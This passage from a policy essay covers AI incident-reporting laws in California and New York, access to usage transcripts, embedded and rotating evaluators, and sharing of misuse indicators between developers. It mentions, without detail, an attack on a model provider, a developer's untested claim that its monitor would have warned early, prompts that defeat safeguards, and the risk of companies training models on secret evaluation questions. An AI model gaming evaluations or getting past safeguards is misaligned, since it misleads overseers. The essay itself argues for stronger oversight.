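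Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72-hour reporting period also starts when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that a critical safety incident has occurred. A company that has the facts therefore can't gain time by putting off the conclusion. The rule is less useful if the evidence is in transcripts that nobody has read.

Neither state was due to publish a summary by December 2026. Both also exempt companies' individual reports from public-records laws, so citizens can't use those laws to find out whether OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to California. The annual summaries may not reveal much either, because if one of a handful of large developers has the year's only serious incident, describing it without identifying the company will be very hard.

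Some of the other duties may be more useful for risk assessment. Both states require large developers to send summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Outsiders otherwise learn very little about internal use. California also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If a company removes sensitive passages from a document it has to publish, it must keep the original for five years, which would help a later investigation.

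The penalties are modest. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, and New York can ask for up to $3 million for repeat violations. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, which is more than $500 million. California's law also protects employees who report problems, but New York's does not. That protection may matter more than the fines, because an employee may be the only person who knows that a company failed to report something.

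### What wider access would achieve and what it would risk

Access to the original records can change what people conclude. METR, for example, could dispute OpenAI's explanation of the Hugging Face attack only because it had read the transcripts.

Access to several companies' records would also help show whether attackers who disappear from one company have moved to another, because the same servers and methods might appear in both companies' records.

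Privacy is the best reason to limit access. People tell AI assistants about their health, debts and political views, and Stein and Dunlop warn that government scanning of these conversations would limit political freedom. I think this rules out routine government access to the text of people's conversations. Privacy is a much weaker objection to sharing statistics about large groups, though tools such as Clio can still leak private details. Volunteers can also donate their conversations, as WildChat's users did, but they may leave out the most sensitive messages if they know others will read them.

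Disclosure also raises security concerns. Details of misuse can teach other attackers what works, and a government database of every developer's known weaknesses would be an attractive target for spies. These are good reasons to delay or restrict the release of technical details, but they don't justify hiding how many incidents a company had.

Companies also worry that data on their customers would show competitors where to expand. Stein and colleagues reply that publishing some of this data may encourage useful competition. Commercial secrecy should matter less than privacy or security here, because what a company loses to competitors may benefit its customers.

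### Arrangements short of publication

An embedded evaluator works inside a company and can read sensitive records without removing them. Outside investigators made useful discoveries in only six days at OpenAI and three weeks at Anthropic. Testing a model only through its answers is a poor substitute for this access, and Ziosi and colleagues cite research suggesting that such tests miss risks.

The company usually decides which outside investigators to admit and what they may examine. OpenAI, for example, did not ask its outside investigators to check its claim that its current monitor would have given early warning of the attack. Ziosi and colleagues describe earlier audits in which the developer chose and paid the auditor, set the scope and could sometimes block publication of bad results. The remedies they mention include shared funding, rotating auditors from a regulator's list, and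 a legal right to publish critical findings.

The right to publish is probably the most important of these. If evaluators need the company's permission to speak, the public can't infer anything from their silence. Rotating evaluators takes extra work, since each new one has to learn how the company's systems work, but it makes it harder for a company to keep a friendly evaluator.

Evaluators also need to keep their test questions secret, because a company that sees them could train its next model to answer them well. Ziosi and colleagues call protecting both sides' secrets "mutual privacy" and say that researchers have barely explored it. They also note that only a few well-resourced organisations can carry out rigorous evaluations, so if every developer were required to have embedded evaluators, there might soon be too few qualified people.

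Confidential reports let a government compare companies without giving attackers a guide. Companies may also be more open if admitting a problem doesn't automatically count against them. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. But Stein and colleagues warn that commercial interests have sometimes conflicted with public safety when governments promised full confidentiality in monitoring other products.

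A government could reduce this problem by publishing how many reports each company filed and how the company looks for incidents, while keeping the technical details secret. British and American institutes test models before release under voluntary agreements, which Stein and colleagues also suggest extending to cover data from use after release. That would be quicker than passing a law, but officials would probably learn most about the companies already most willing to cooperate.

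Developers can often warn one another faster directly than through a regulator. Bengio and colleagues compare shared incident reporting to the way competing aircraft manufacturers pool accident data. Such sharing should work best for facts that another company can check in its own records, such as the address of an attacker's server or a prompt that defeats safeguards.

Sharing the names of banned customers is riskier. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, for example, used a key stolen from a customer. If every developer had copied a ban on that customer, one company's mistake would have shut an innocent business out of all the leading models. Companies should therefore share the evidence behind a ban and let each recipient decide for itself.
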